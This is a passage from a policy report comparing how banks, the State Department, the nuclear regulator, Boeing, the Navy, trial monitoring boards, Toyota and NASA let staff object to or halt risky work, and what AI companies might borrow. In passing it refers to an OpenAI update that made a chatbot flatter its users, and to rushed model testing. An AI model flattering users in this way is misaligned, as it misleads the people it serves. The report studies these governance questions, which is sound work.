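But lasting caution can't explain the whole result. If it did, the link between strong risk departments and low tail risk should shrink when each bank is compared only with itself, yet it grew from about 5% to about 13%. Banks may instead have become more cautious during the period. For example, a new chief executive who dislikes risk might sell the dangerous assets and promote the risk officer in the same year. To address this, the researchers used changes at similar banks to predict changes in each bank's risk department,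 assuming that banks copy each other's organisation charts for reasons unrelated to their own risk. The results held up, although the same events also tend to frighten similar banks. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that both explanations probably matter and are very hard to separate.

Selection can also make officers look worse than they are, if weaker companies are more likely to appoint them. Robert Hoyt and André Liebenberg's study of 26 US companies that had announced a chief risk officer suggested that an appointment might be a sign of weakness, according to the Risk.net article *CROs mean more debt, says study*.

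A law requiring AI companies to appoint a chief safety officer might achieve very little by itself, because companies could comply by giving the title to someone with no staff, low pay and no access to the board.

### Sustainability officers and diversity managers

Two studies outside banking are more encouraging about giving a named person responsibility for a goal. Fu, Tang and Chen (2020) studied chief sustainability officers at S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2014. Outside raters found more socially responsible activity and less irresponsible activity at companies with such an officer. The effect on irresponsible activity was larger, and it is more relevant here because restraining a deployment means preventing harm. But the ratings partly reflect what companies publish about themselves, and publishing is one of the first things a new sustainability officer does. Companies that wanted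 to behave better may also have been more likely to create the post.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied which diversity policies led to more women and Black people in management, using a survey of 708 US workplaces and the workforce reports those workplaces filed with the federal government from 1971 to 2002. Training managers about bias and scoring them on diversity did little. Workplaces saw the broadest gains after they made specific people responsible, through diversity managers, committees and plans with targets. Doing so also made some of the other policies work better.

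This study and the one on bank risk officers, both co-written by Frank Dobbin, reached opposite conclusions, probably because of what managers were doing before the specialists arrived. Few managers in the diversity study had been working hard to promote women and Black employees, so a specialist had little effort to displace. Traders had at least some reason to restrain themselves, and could stop when a risk officer arrived. The diversity goal was also harder to redefine, because "more Black managers" is specific and the government received the numbers every year. "Manage the bank's risk" was vague enough for risk officers to turn it into "use all the risk we are allowed".

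AI safety has some of both problems. Engineers who build a model often notice its faults first, as traders do with their own positions, so a company would lose something if its engineers left safety to a specialist. "Safe enough to release" is also a vague goal, closer to "manage risk" than to a headcount.

### How ethics and compliance officers win standing

Chief ethics and compliance officers predate AI ethics staff, and their jobs exist mostly because of the law. Since 1991, US sentencing guidelines have let judges reduce the fine of a convicted company that had an effective compliance programme. A 2004 amendment added that whoever runs the programme should have direct access to the board. Over three decades, judges granted the reduction to only 11 of nearly 5,000 convicted organisations, according to the US Sentencing Commission. Prosecutors matter more, because they can decline to charge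 a company that has a good programme. The Commission's count doesn't include companies that were never charged.

Treviño and co-authors (2014) interviewed ethics and compliance officers and found that legal backing did not give them standing inside their companies. Colleagues saw them as police, a cost, or people who didn't understand the business. The officers therefore spent much of their time earning credibility. They built alliances with senior managers, learned to present ethics in commercial terms, and used scandals at other companies to show what could go wrong.

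This work is necessary, but an officer who has spent two years becoming a trusted partner of the sales department has more influence over small decisions and more to lose by opposing a large one. The interviews can show how officers understand this trade-off, but not how many decisions they changed. The Justice Department's guidance on judging compliance programmes addresses that more directly, telling prosecutors to ask whether compliance concerns have ever led the company to stop or modify a deal. Few AI companies publish whether such concerns have ever stopped or modified a launch.

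### What interviews with AI ethics staff found

Technology companies began hiring AI ethics staff in significant numbers in the late 2010s. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed some of the first, whom they called "ethics owners" because their companies had made them responsible for a problem that affected every department. They found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented engineers are the best judges of their own work, that technical problems have technical solutions, and that the market will decide what is acceptable. Checklists and bias-detection tools fitted these beliefs well, but asking whether the company should build a product at all did not.

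Rakova and co-authors (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Most described work that began after bad press or pressure from regulators, when the product already existed. Their employers judged them by measures such as growth or revenue, which were designed for other jobs, and it was often unclear who was responsible for acting on their findings.

Ali and co-authors (2023) interviewed about 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products, and found a gap between their companies' stated policies and what the companies did. They identified three obstacles. Launches took priority over everything else, ethical problems were hard to quantify at companies that relied on metrics, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on. People who raised problems had little formal backing, so they took a personal risk, which was greater for those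 from marginalised groups.

These studies describe companies before frontier models became dangerous enough to draw close government attention, and people who agree to be interviewed about ethics at work may be more frustrated than average. Still, OpenAI's later record fits all three obstacles that Ali and co-authors describe. The company rushed its tests of GPT-4o, testers' doubts about the update that made the model flatter users were not backed by measurements, and the safety teams were repeatedly reorganised.

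Some safety concerns now come with measurements and written thresholds, as Astra's hacking ability did. The people in the interview studies had almost nothing like that. Many ethical concerns still have neither, including how attached users become to a chatbot and whose values it reflects.

### How ethics staff get a product changed

Staff without stop authority have four main ways to change a product, and usually need more than one.

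Persuasion works best early in a project. An engineer who hears in the first month that a feature will be unfair to some users can often redesign it in an afternoon, while the same objection a week before launch threatens the launch date. But officers rely on personal contacts to hear about a feature that early, and a reorganisation destroys those contacts.

In 2020, Twitter users showed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter said that October that it would rely less on automatic cropping, months before its researchers published their tests of the algorithm. They reported in 2021 that it favoured white people by about 4 percentage points and women over men by about 8. Twitter began showing whole photographs on phones and let users choose their own crop. This is one of the clearest cases of ethics staff and a product change appearing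 together, but the users' complaints probably started the change and the measurements helped to settle how far it went. The researchers argued that numbers could not settle whether to crop automatically, because even an evenly balanced algorithm would take the choice away from the person who posted the photograph.

Legal risk gets the attention of people who don't care about ethics. An ethics officer who can say that a lending model might break discrimination law has the support of the company's lawyers, who can usually delay a launch. But this argument covers only what might be illegal. An officer who relies on it for years can end up duplicating the legal department's work, with no argument against a lawful product that harms people.

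Finally, a sponsor is a senior executive who will take the ethics team's side when a product manager refuses. A sponsor can give the team something close to a veto, but that power belongs to the sponsor and ends when the sponsor leaves or loses interest. Twitter's leaders supported its ethics team in 2021, but Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed nearly the whole team within days.

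### OpenAI's head of ethics

Chloé Bakalar, previously Meta's chief ethicist, became OpenAI's head of ethics in August 2025 and left quietly the following July. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI's Only Ethicist Reportedly Left Last Month. She Wasn’t Replaced*, cites a Financial Times report in which an unnamed source said she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no successor. She worked on ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. OpenAI said that "AI ethics doesn’t live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams consider ethics as they build models.

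There are reasonable arguments for making ethics part of every researcher's job instead of leaving it to one ethicist. One person cannot follow every product at a company of several thousand people, and the licensing effect described by Pernell and colleagues suggests that having an ethicist might even encourage other employees to stop thinking about ethics. Researchers who work on a model every day also hear about problems earlier. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a similar argument about safety in July 2026, when he said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

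But the studies support putting someone in charge of ethics more than they support having no one in charge. In Kalev and colleagues' workplaces, making particular people responsible worked, while training and evaluating all managers, the closest equivalent to making ethics everyone's job, did the least. The licensing result is a reason to keep other people responsible alongside the specialist, but it gives no reason to think that they become more careful when the specialist leaves. Ali and co-authors' interviews suggest that an ethical concern handled only within a product team competes with the launch date, and that the team's manager is usually judged by the launch.

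Microsoft made a similar argument in 2020, when it cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven and moved most of the others into product groups. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft dismissed the remaining seven in March 2023, while it was racing to put OpenAI's models into its products. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its responsible AI rules. Some of the dismissed staff said their job had been to turn those rules into product changes, and that nobody else was clearly doing it.

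OpenAI also doesn't apply the argument consistently, because it still has a head of safety systems, who publicly defended the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The topics that Bakalar worked on need someone in charge more than most. The Preparedness Framework has written rules for what staff do when a model crosses a hacking threshold, but it has no threshold for how a chatbot affects its users' relationships or beliefs. Somebody therefore has to notice when a model makes lonely people more dependent on it, and decide that it matters.

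No public account describes a launch or product that OpenAI changed on Bakalar's advice, or an argument that she lost. The company gave no reason for her departure. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) places it among several senior exits as safety concerns grew, but that doesn't establish that she left over safety. If she had only an advisory role and no staff, the bank studies suggest that her post may have made little difference. OpenAI could make its claim much easier to believe by naming the team that can delay a launch over a harm that its framework doesn't cover, and giving one example of when that team did so.

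## Do internal dissent channels change decisions?

Most employees who notice a problem aren't employed to object to decisions, as inspectors general, risk officers and ethicists are. A dissent channel gives them an official way to object, with a promise of a reply and protection from reprisal. The State Department's channel, the oldest in the US government, has rarely changed a major policy. Staff at the nuclear regulator have won some narrower, technical changes, but many fear that objecting will hurt their careers. AI companies mostly offer something closer to a misconduct hotline, which is poorly suited to an engineer who thinks a lawful launch is a mistake.

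### How the State Department's channel works

In 1970 diplomats signed a letter opposing the US invasion of Cambodia, and somebody leaked it. President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire the signers, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). The department kept them, and in February 1971 it gave its officers the right to submit dissenting statements. The rules in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) set out what happens to one:

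1. Any US citizen employed by the department or the US Agency for International Development (USAID) may file a message. Contractors and retired staff may not. The message must concern substantive foreign policy, and the author should have tried the ordinary channels first.
2. No supervisor has to approve the message. An ambassador who receives one must send it on promptly, whether or not he or she agrees with it.
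3. The Policy Planning Staff, an office that works directly for the secretary of state, immediately gives copies to the secretary and a few other senior officials.
4. The head of that office acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.
5. Nobody may punish the author or criticise the dissent in a performance review. The inspector general investigates complaints of reprisal, and offenders can lose their jobs.

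These rules don't require anyone to reconsider the policy, or to wait for the reply before carrying it out. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of channels at six agencies, calls this arrangement a reporting mechanism because it only ensures that leaders know about the disagreement. Several former employees told POGO that replies may just restate the existing policy. The dissenter also has less power than a formal adviser, who at least hears about a decision before it happens.

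Diplomats have typically used the State Department's dissent channel five to ten times a year. Use peaked at 33 messages in 1977 and, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), was lowest in 2000, with two. Low use could mean that staff are afraid or that they can disagree openly without the channel. In interviews during the Reagan administration, many diplomats told Kai Bird flatly that they feared using it (*Dissent in the Foreign Service*, Alicia Patterson Foundation).

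### Syria, the travel ban and Kabul

In June 2016, 51 diplomats signed a message urging air strikes on the Syrian government to force it to respect a ceasefire. It leaked to the press. The message put their dissent on record and got several of them a meeting with John Kerry, the secretary of state, who reportedly sympathised but could not order air strikes. President Obama did not change course. The United States did attack Syrian government forces the following April, but under a different president and in response to a chemical attack.

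In January 2017 about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's order barring citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States. Before they had submitted it, Trump's press secretary said that such officials "should either get with the program or they can go". The administration replaced the order with a narrower one in March, but a federal judge had blocked the original by then, which explains the change much better than the message does. This message, too, only left a record. Collecting so many signatures also has a drawback, since a document seen by a thousand people is unlikely to stay confidential.

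The Kabul cable is the hardest of the three to judge. The Wall Street Journal later reported that 23 staff at the US embassy in Afghanistan warned on 13 July 2021 that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. They urged the State Department to start evacuation flights by 1 August. The next day, the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, and the first landed in Virginia on 30 July. Officials had probably planned the flights before they read the cable, since a government can hardly organise an airlift overnight. But Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told senators that year that he had factored what he read "into my thinking and into my actions", according to The Foreign Service Journal. At most, the cable changed how the government carried out its decision to withdraw.

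Outsiders can't check Blinken's account, because the cable is still secret. According to GW Law, when a House committee demanded the cable, Blinken replied that internal rules allowed only senior department officials to see such messages. He later let committee members read a redacted copy in private. The timetable was also too slow, since thirty working days from 13 July ended on 24 August, nine days after Kabul fell.

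The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) reviewed the few messages then public and concluded that they may rarely affect foreign policy. It found one apparent exception, a leaked 1992 message on Bosnia that some credit with helping to produce the 1995 Dayton peace agreement. But three years of war came between the message and the agreement, including the Srebrenica massacre and a NATO bombing campaign, so the message can only have been a small part of the cause.

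A Foreign Service Journal article takes a more favourable view, saying that messages have led the department to adapt policies or shift timetables. Dorman's *Letter from the Editor* notes that one of the article's two authors had recently been deputy director of the office that runs the channel. That job gave her a stake in the channel's reputation, but also access to messages that nobody else could read. The public cases are also a biased sample, because people leak messages about wars and presidents, not about office structure.

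Modest requests seem to fare better than those that ask a president to give up a policy. In 2013 a diplomat, David Holmes, complained that the department had split responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan in a confusing way, and leaders reassessed the arrangement, according to the citation for an award he later received. The same year, José Garzón used USAID's separate dissent channel to object that the agency employed too few Hispanic staff. The agency found that requiring a master's degree screened out a disproportionate number of minority applicants, and it changed its hiring standards.

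### How a channel can contain dissent

In *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* (The Nation), the historian Hannah Gurman argued that the channel lets leaders contain dissent as well as hear it. Nixon's officials created it while trying to stop leaks. William Macomber, who was in charge of reforming the department, said dissent was very important but "we want to keep it in the house".

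A dissent channel can protect an official's right to disagree with a policy without making its supporters debate him. In 1994, an American diplomat named Merry wrote a message on US policy towards Russia and wanted to send it across the government, but the Treasury objected. He used the State Department's Dissent Channel instead, where only a handful of senior officials had a right to see it. According to the National Security Archive's *The Long Telegram of the 1990s*, the department later refused to give Merry a copy of his own message, and the public saw it only after a lawsuit.

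Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because some diplomats will write candidly only if they expect nobody outside the department to read it. Gurman also found that the department promoted many dissenters to senior posts and dismissed remarkably few, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the channel is mainly a trap.

Whether the State Department's Dissent Channel keeps dissent from getting out depends on what the officer would have done without it. An officer who would have kept quiet now tells the secretary, so leaders hear more. One who would have gone to Congress may instead wait 60 working days and get only a polite reply. Thomas Boyatt, who ran the department's work on Cyprus during the 1974 Turkish invasion, was an example of the second case. He kept his criticism of US policy inside the department because he thought leaking it would discredit later dissenters, and wrote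 after retiring that the decision had "haunted" him.

The protection against reprisal is weaker than the rules suggest. In 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation the following year, and Smith received a formal reprimand but kept her post. Promotions depend heavily on reputation, so a manager can also seriously harm a dissenter's career without leaving evidence. Talking Points Memo's *State Dept. Officials Accused Of Retaliation Handle Internal ‘Dissent Channel’* reported that during the first Trump administration, officials accused of punishing career staff were running the channel. Gurman told the site that these officials could probably see dissenters' names.

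*Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (Parkhomenko, 2026) describes a cable that ten officers sent in March 2025 opposing the dismantling of USAID. Members of Congress made inquiries, but the administration dismantled the agency anyway, and one of the officers recalled that the secretary of state had publicly denied that the cable existed. Fox News reported that the State Department also made "fidelity" a criterion for hiring and promotion that year. In August the diplomats' union warned members that any statement "can be politicized and used against you", according to AlterNet's *'Uncharted territory'*, which relayed an NBC report. The dissent channel still formally exists, but the protection it promises depends on whether leaders honor it.

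### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, created a dissent process in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Unlike the State Department, the NRC has to investigate an objection and reach a conclusion. Employees and contractors can file a "differing professional opinion" against an established position on a technical, legal or policy issue (NRC 2023). As POGO described the process in 2020, a panel, normally of at least three people from outside the filer's chain of command, examines documents and interviews staff. The filer can suggest candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager then decides, and an employee who loses can appeal to the agency's top career official. Since 2006, staff have also been able to object formally to a draft through a process called non-concurrence.

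Few people file differing opinions. NRC (2014) counted 28 over about ten years, 24 of which the agency had decided. From 2010 to 2018, staff filed slightly more than three differing opinions and almost 15 non-concurrences a year. The agency's count did not include how many filers won, and a simple success rate could mislead because a manager can reject the main claim and still order changes. In 2019, for example, an employee who had objected to the agency's position on reactor fuel lost at first and appealed. The agency then clarified its policies and thanked him for several "important changes". POGO found that policy changes and clarifications were not uncommon.

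Persuading the agency to shut something down is harder. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that it should not run until its owner showed the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his argument the next year, and the plant kept running.

Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. A review that slow can still be useful for a reactor, which runs for decades, but an AI company could build, test and release a model before the review ended. The NRC introduced a revised process in March 2026 to shorten reviews, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It was responding partly to a presidential order to reform the agency and speed up licensing, so faster reviews may not be better. Non-concurrence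 is the more useful process for AI companies to copy, because staff can object before anyone announces a decision.

The agency's managers value the programme for more than its results. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, found broad agreement among those interviewed that they would keep the programme even if no objection ever changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a decent reason to have a channel, but it means the channel's survival is not evidence that it changes decisions.

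Staff surveys give a mixed picture of reprisals. In the agency's 2014 figures, 15% of employees were unwilling to file a differing opinion, 18% worried that filing one would harm their careers and 46% were unsure. The agency also surveyed the 12 employees who had filed one and still worked there. All nine who replied said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had improved the final decision. But the survey left out people who had quit, and they might have been less content.

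A 2016 survey of people who had filed dissents found the opposite, with 100% of respondents reporting negative consequences such as lost duties or exclusion from meetings. That figure may rest on very few people. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* calls it prima facie evidence of a chilling effect at the agency because "at least one worker" felt that filing had negative consequences.

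Other evidence suggests that the fear is widespread and long-standing. In a 2015 agency-wide survey, 20% of staff did not believe they could raise concerns without retaliation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General noted in a 2000 audit that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found staff afraid of reprisals. Managers feel the stigma too. Troy Pruett, who oversaw reactor projects in one of the agency's four regions, filed a differing opinion and then wrote that senior executives had compared such filings to "nuclear bombs". The surveys measure fear and perceived retaliation, which do not prove that retaliation occurred, but fear alone can stop an engineer from filing.

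### What corporate hotlines show

The largest study of internal reporting, Stubben and Welch (2020), analyzed more than a million reports from about a thousand US public companies, using data from NAVEX, a firm that runs whistleblowing hotlines for other businesses. A one-standard-deviation increase in employees' use of their company's reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower total settlements over the following three years.

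If companies received more reports merely because they had more misconduct, they should also have faced more lawsuits, but they faced fewer. Stubben and Welch attribute this to managers hearing about problems early enough to fix them before anybody sues.

But the study shows only a correlation, and it can't rule out that well-run companies have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Employees report more when they trust their managers, and trustworthy managers probably break the law less often. A company that promoted its hotline without changing how managers behave might get more reports without facing fewer lawsuits. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of dangerous decisions. Many hotline reports concern matters such as harassment or expenses, which a manager can resolve by disciplining whoever broke the rule. Acting on a report that a model is unsafe to launch would mean holding back a product.

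### Channels at AI companies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it mostly covers illegal acts and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. The signers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just described the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. They asked companies to make four commitments:

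- not to stop people from criticising the company over risks, or punish them by taking away shares they had earned
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed

The first request was aimed at OpenAI, which had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or lose their vested shares. After Vox exposed this in May 2024, Altman apologised and the company released former staff from the agreements.

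OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024. Employees can report suspected breaches of law or company policy to managers or through an anonymous hotline, the company promises not to retaliate, and employees remain free to go to government agencies. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, they can use the same route for concerns about how the company applies the framework. These provisions cover much of the first two requests, but they don't include an outside expert body or a right to go public. The policy promises that somebody will look into a report, but it doesn't commit the company to delaying a launch while that happens.

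The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches anonymously and barred agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can't easily hold a company to a policy they can't read. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose their channels for reporting incidents involving models they run internally.

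It is harder to tell whether staff trust these channels. AI companies rarely publish anything like the NRC's surveys, so outsiders have to rely on individual cases. For example, three OpenAI researchers said in 2026 that their dismissal had frightened colleagues into silence. Companies could easily ask the NRC's questions in their own staff surveys and publish how many people know about the channel, would use it, and expect to suffer for using it.

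### What the law protects, and the gap it leaves

By late 2026 some AI staff had legal protection as well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent. The state included such protection in SB 53 three months later.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower law |
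|---|---|---|
| Applies to AI companies from | January 2026 | August 2026, for breaches of the AI Act |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of EU law, or an act that defeats its purpose |
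| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues able to investigate | The company and public authorities; the public in some circumstances |
| What the company must do | Large developers must offer an anonymous channel, update the reporter monthly and brief directors quarterly | Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months |

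The California law partly meets the 2024 letter's request, since an employee can report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. But the danger must be a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that makes a million lonely people slightly worse off does not qualify, because the harm is spread across separate conversations. The concerns of the testers who felt that OpenAI's flattering 2025 update was slightly off would not have qualified either.

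The law also protects people who report that a company has broken its published safety framework. But if Not For Private Gain's reading of OpenAI's two frameworks is right, an employee who reported that the company had bypassed its advisory group might be reporting a broken promise rather than a breach of the law.

European law protects more people than California's AI law does and, unlike California's, sometimes protects staff who go to the press. They can do so if official routes fail to produce appropriate action, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But the European rules cover only reports about breaches of law, so the employee has to connect the danger to a legal duty. That is sometimes possible, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It is much harder when the company has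 assessed the risks and documented the assessment properly, but reached a conclusion the employee thinks is wrong.

Federal law protects government employees who report illegality or substantial and specific dangers to public safety, but POGO found that it does not cover many kinds of policy disagreement. The office that enforces the law told POGO that the law's application to dissent channels was "untested". A civil servant who objects to an agency's AI system as lawful but unwise might therefore not be protected.

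Even full protection from retaliation gives an employee only the right to report a concern. Neither California nor the EU requires a company to pause a launch while it considers a report, and a monthly update could easily arrive after the release date. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms, by contrast, makes a pause the default. If safety testers objected to a launch in writing, a company could similarly hold it for a few days until a named executive answered in writing. Dissenters would then have the power to delay a decision briefly, which the State Department has not given its diplomats in over 50 years.

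## What makes the authority to stop work in other dangerous industries?

Aircraft makers, navies, drug companies and carmakers have long relied on insiders who can stop dangerous work. Some use that power every day, while others hold it for years without refusing anything. Who has to prove what, who decides the insiders' pay, and whether anyone outside supports them when they refuse explain more of this difference than courage does. AI companies could copy most of these arrangements, but using them would be harder because the companies lack agreed standards for what is safe, and a company that stops work may fall behind rivals that don't.

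### Boeing's delegated certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. An authorised Boeing engineer examines a design or a test result and decides, on the FAA's behalf, whether it meets the rules. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported directly to it. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX there were about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw their work.

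A certifier could formally refuse to approve a design, but refusing meant obstructing the company that paid them. In a letter to colleagues, DeFazio and Larsen, two Democrats who led a House investigation of the MAX, described an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who chose to respond may not be typical, so these percentages are rough. But an engineer who is afraid to report pressure probably won't resist it by refusing to approve a design.

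The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in 2020, describes how Boeing staff worried in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function could bring more certification work and pilot training. They planned to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. According to DeFazio and Larsen, Boeing later told the FAA at least twice that the pilots' manual need not mention MCAS because it worked only far outside normal flight. MCAS activated in normal flight on both planes that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

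Braver certifiers might not have been enough, because the FAA did not reliably back its staff. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020).

WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Democratic staff wrote the report, but their evidence included an estimated 600,000 pages of documents, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* objects that Boeing was hardly under financial pressure, since it made record profits in those years. That is true, but Boeing could still have been in a hurry because Airbus had launched a more efficient rival first.

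In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each engineer Boeing selects as a certifier, gave certifiers FAA advisers they can contact directly, and introduced fines for companies that interfere with certifiers. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the certifiers' unit in ways that made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. The FAA took over issuing the final inspection certificates for each new MAX in 2019 and let Boeing issue some of them again in September 2025.

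### Naval reactors and submarine safety

The head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion office, Naval Reactors, is much harder to push aside. Admiral Hyman Rickover built the office from the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. The law now sets the director's term at eight years, and commanders who want a ship at sea cannot end it early because the director said no. The director also holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The office controls reactor design, operating standards and training, and keeps its own representatives in the shipyards.

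The Navy's nuclear ships have travelled more than 170 million miles without a reactor accident. The office that designs the reactors also judges their safety, which looks like a conflict of interest. The director's long term probably helps, because a director is likely to still be in charge when the results of a bad decision appear. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have one-year terms. But a protected post can also shelter misconduct. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts worth more than $60,000 from a shipbuilder.

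The submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, began after USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in the sea. Before the submarine sailed, shipyard workers had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound, and about 14% fell below standard. At that rate, some 400 joints would have been defective, but the yard stopped testing and the Navy sent the submarine to sea.

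SUBSAFE reversed the burden of proof. It covers the parts that keep water out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. A submarine is certified only if a record, such as a measurement or a test result, shows that each of those parts meets the standard. A part without a record fails, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. The Navy also divides the work among three groups. Programme managers control the budget and schedule, a separate technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety office audits both. A manager who is running late can choose only among the options that the technical authority has accepted.

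Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have a SUBSAFE certificate. Some of this improvement must come from better submarines, since many of the boats lost early on were small and crude. But modern technology doesn't explain all of it, because the Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines between 1970 and 2000. Those navies differed from the American one in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate what SUBSAFE contributed.

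### Boards that stop clinical trials

A large clinical trial usually has a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians whom the trial's sponsor appoints. Unlike the sponsor and the trial's doctors, the board knows which patients are getting the drug. It looks at the results several times during the trial, then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

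Checking a trial's results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing, one test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, but five evenly spaced tests have about a 14% chance of showing one at least once. So the statisticians set stricter limits in advance. Under a common method, O'Brien–Fleming, a trial with five looks stops at the first only if a result that extreme would occur by chance no more than about five times in a million. By the last look, the limit is about 4%. Boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping when a drug seems to be killing people. They can also depart from the limits, but everyone involved knows the limits before there are results to argue about.

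These boards only advise, yet companies rarely defy them. In December 2006 the board monitoring Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group, out of about 15,000 patients. Pfizer abandoned the drug the same day, though it had spent around $800 million on it and its chief executive had praised it to investors two days earlier. The company had little choice, because doctors would have refused to keep giving patients the drug and regulators would have refused to approve it.

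Outside support also mattered in March 2021, when AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring board told the company and the US government that the figure might rest on outdated data. A federal health institute made the board's concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% that week. The board could not correct a press release itself, but it could report directly to an agency that could embarrass the company.

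### Toyota's line-stopping cord

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord. A team leader comes to help, and if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area, the line stops. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, nobody may punish the worker for it. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reported that each worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

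Frequent use makes stopping ordinary, so a worker who pulls the cord to stop the production line over a loose bolt isn't accusing anyone. But a safety officer who refuses a launch for the first time is making a dramatic statement.

A factory in Fremont, California, is unusually good evidence that rules can matter more than the people working under them. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of absenteeism and poor quality. It reopened in 1984 as a joint venture run on Toyota's methods, with mostly the same workers. Within about two years its productivity had nearly doubled and its quality was among the best in the country. But Toyota's managers had also introduced teams, training and a promise to avoid layoffs, so the cord that let workers stop the line can explain only part of the improvement.

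The cord also helps only in workplaces that have one. In December 2023, investigators found 174 irregularities in safety testing at Daihatsu, a carmaker owned by Toyota, some going back decades. The investigators blamed extremely tight development schedules. Test engineers there had no accepted way to stop the launch of a new model, which resembles the release of an AI system more closely than work on an assembly line does.

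### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. NASA had already lost Challenger in 1986 after managers launched it despite engineers' objections. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing and managers declined to get them. The accident board wrote that the engineers had found themselves "having to prove that the situation was unsafe". It recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules, to set standards and approve all exceptions to them. The Navy's programmes were among the models for this authority.

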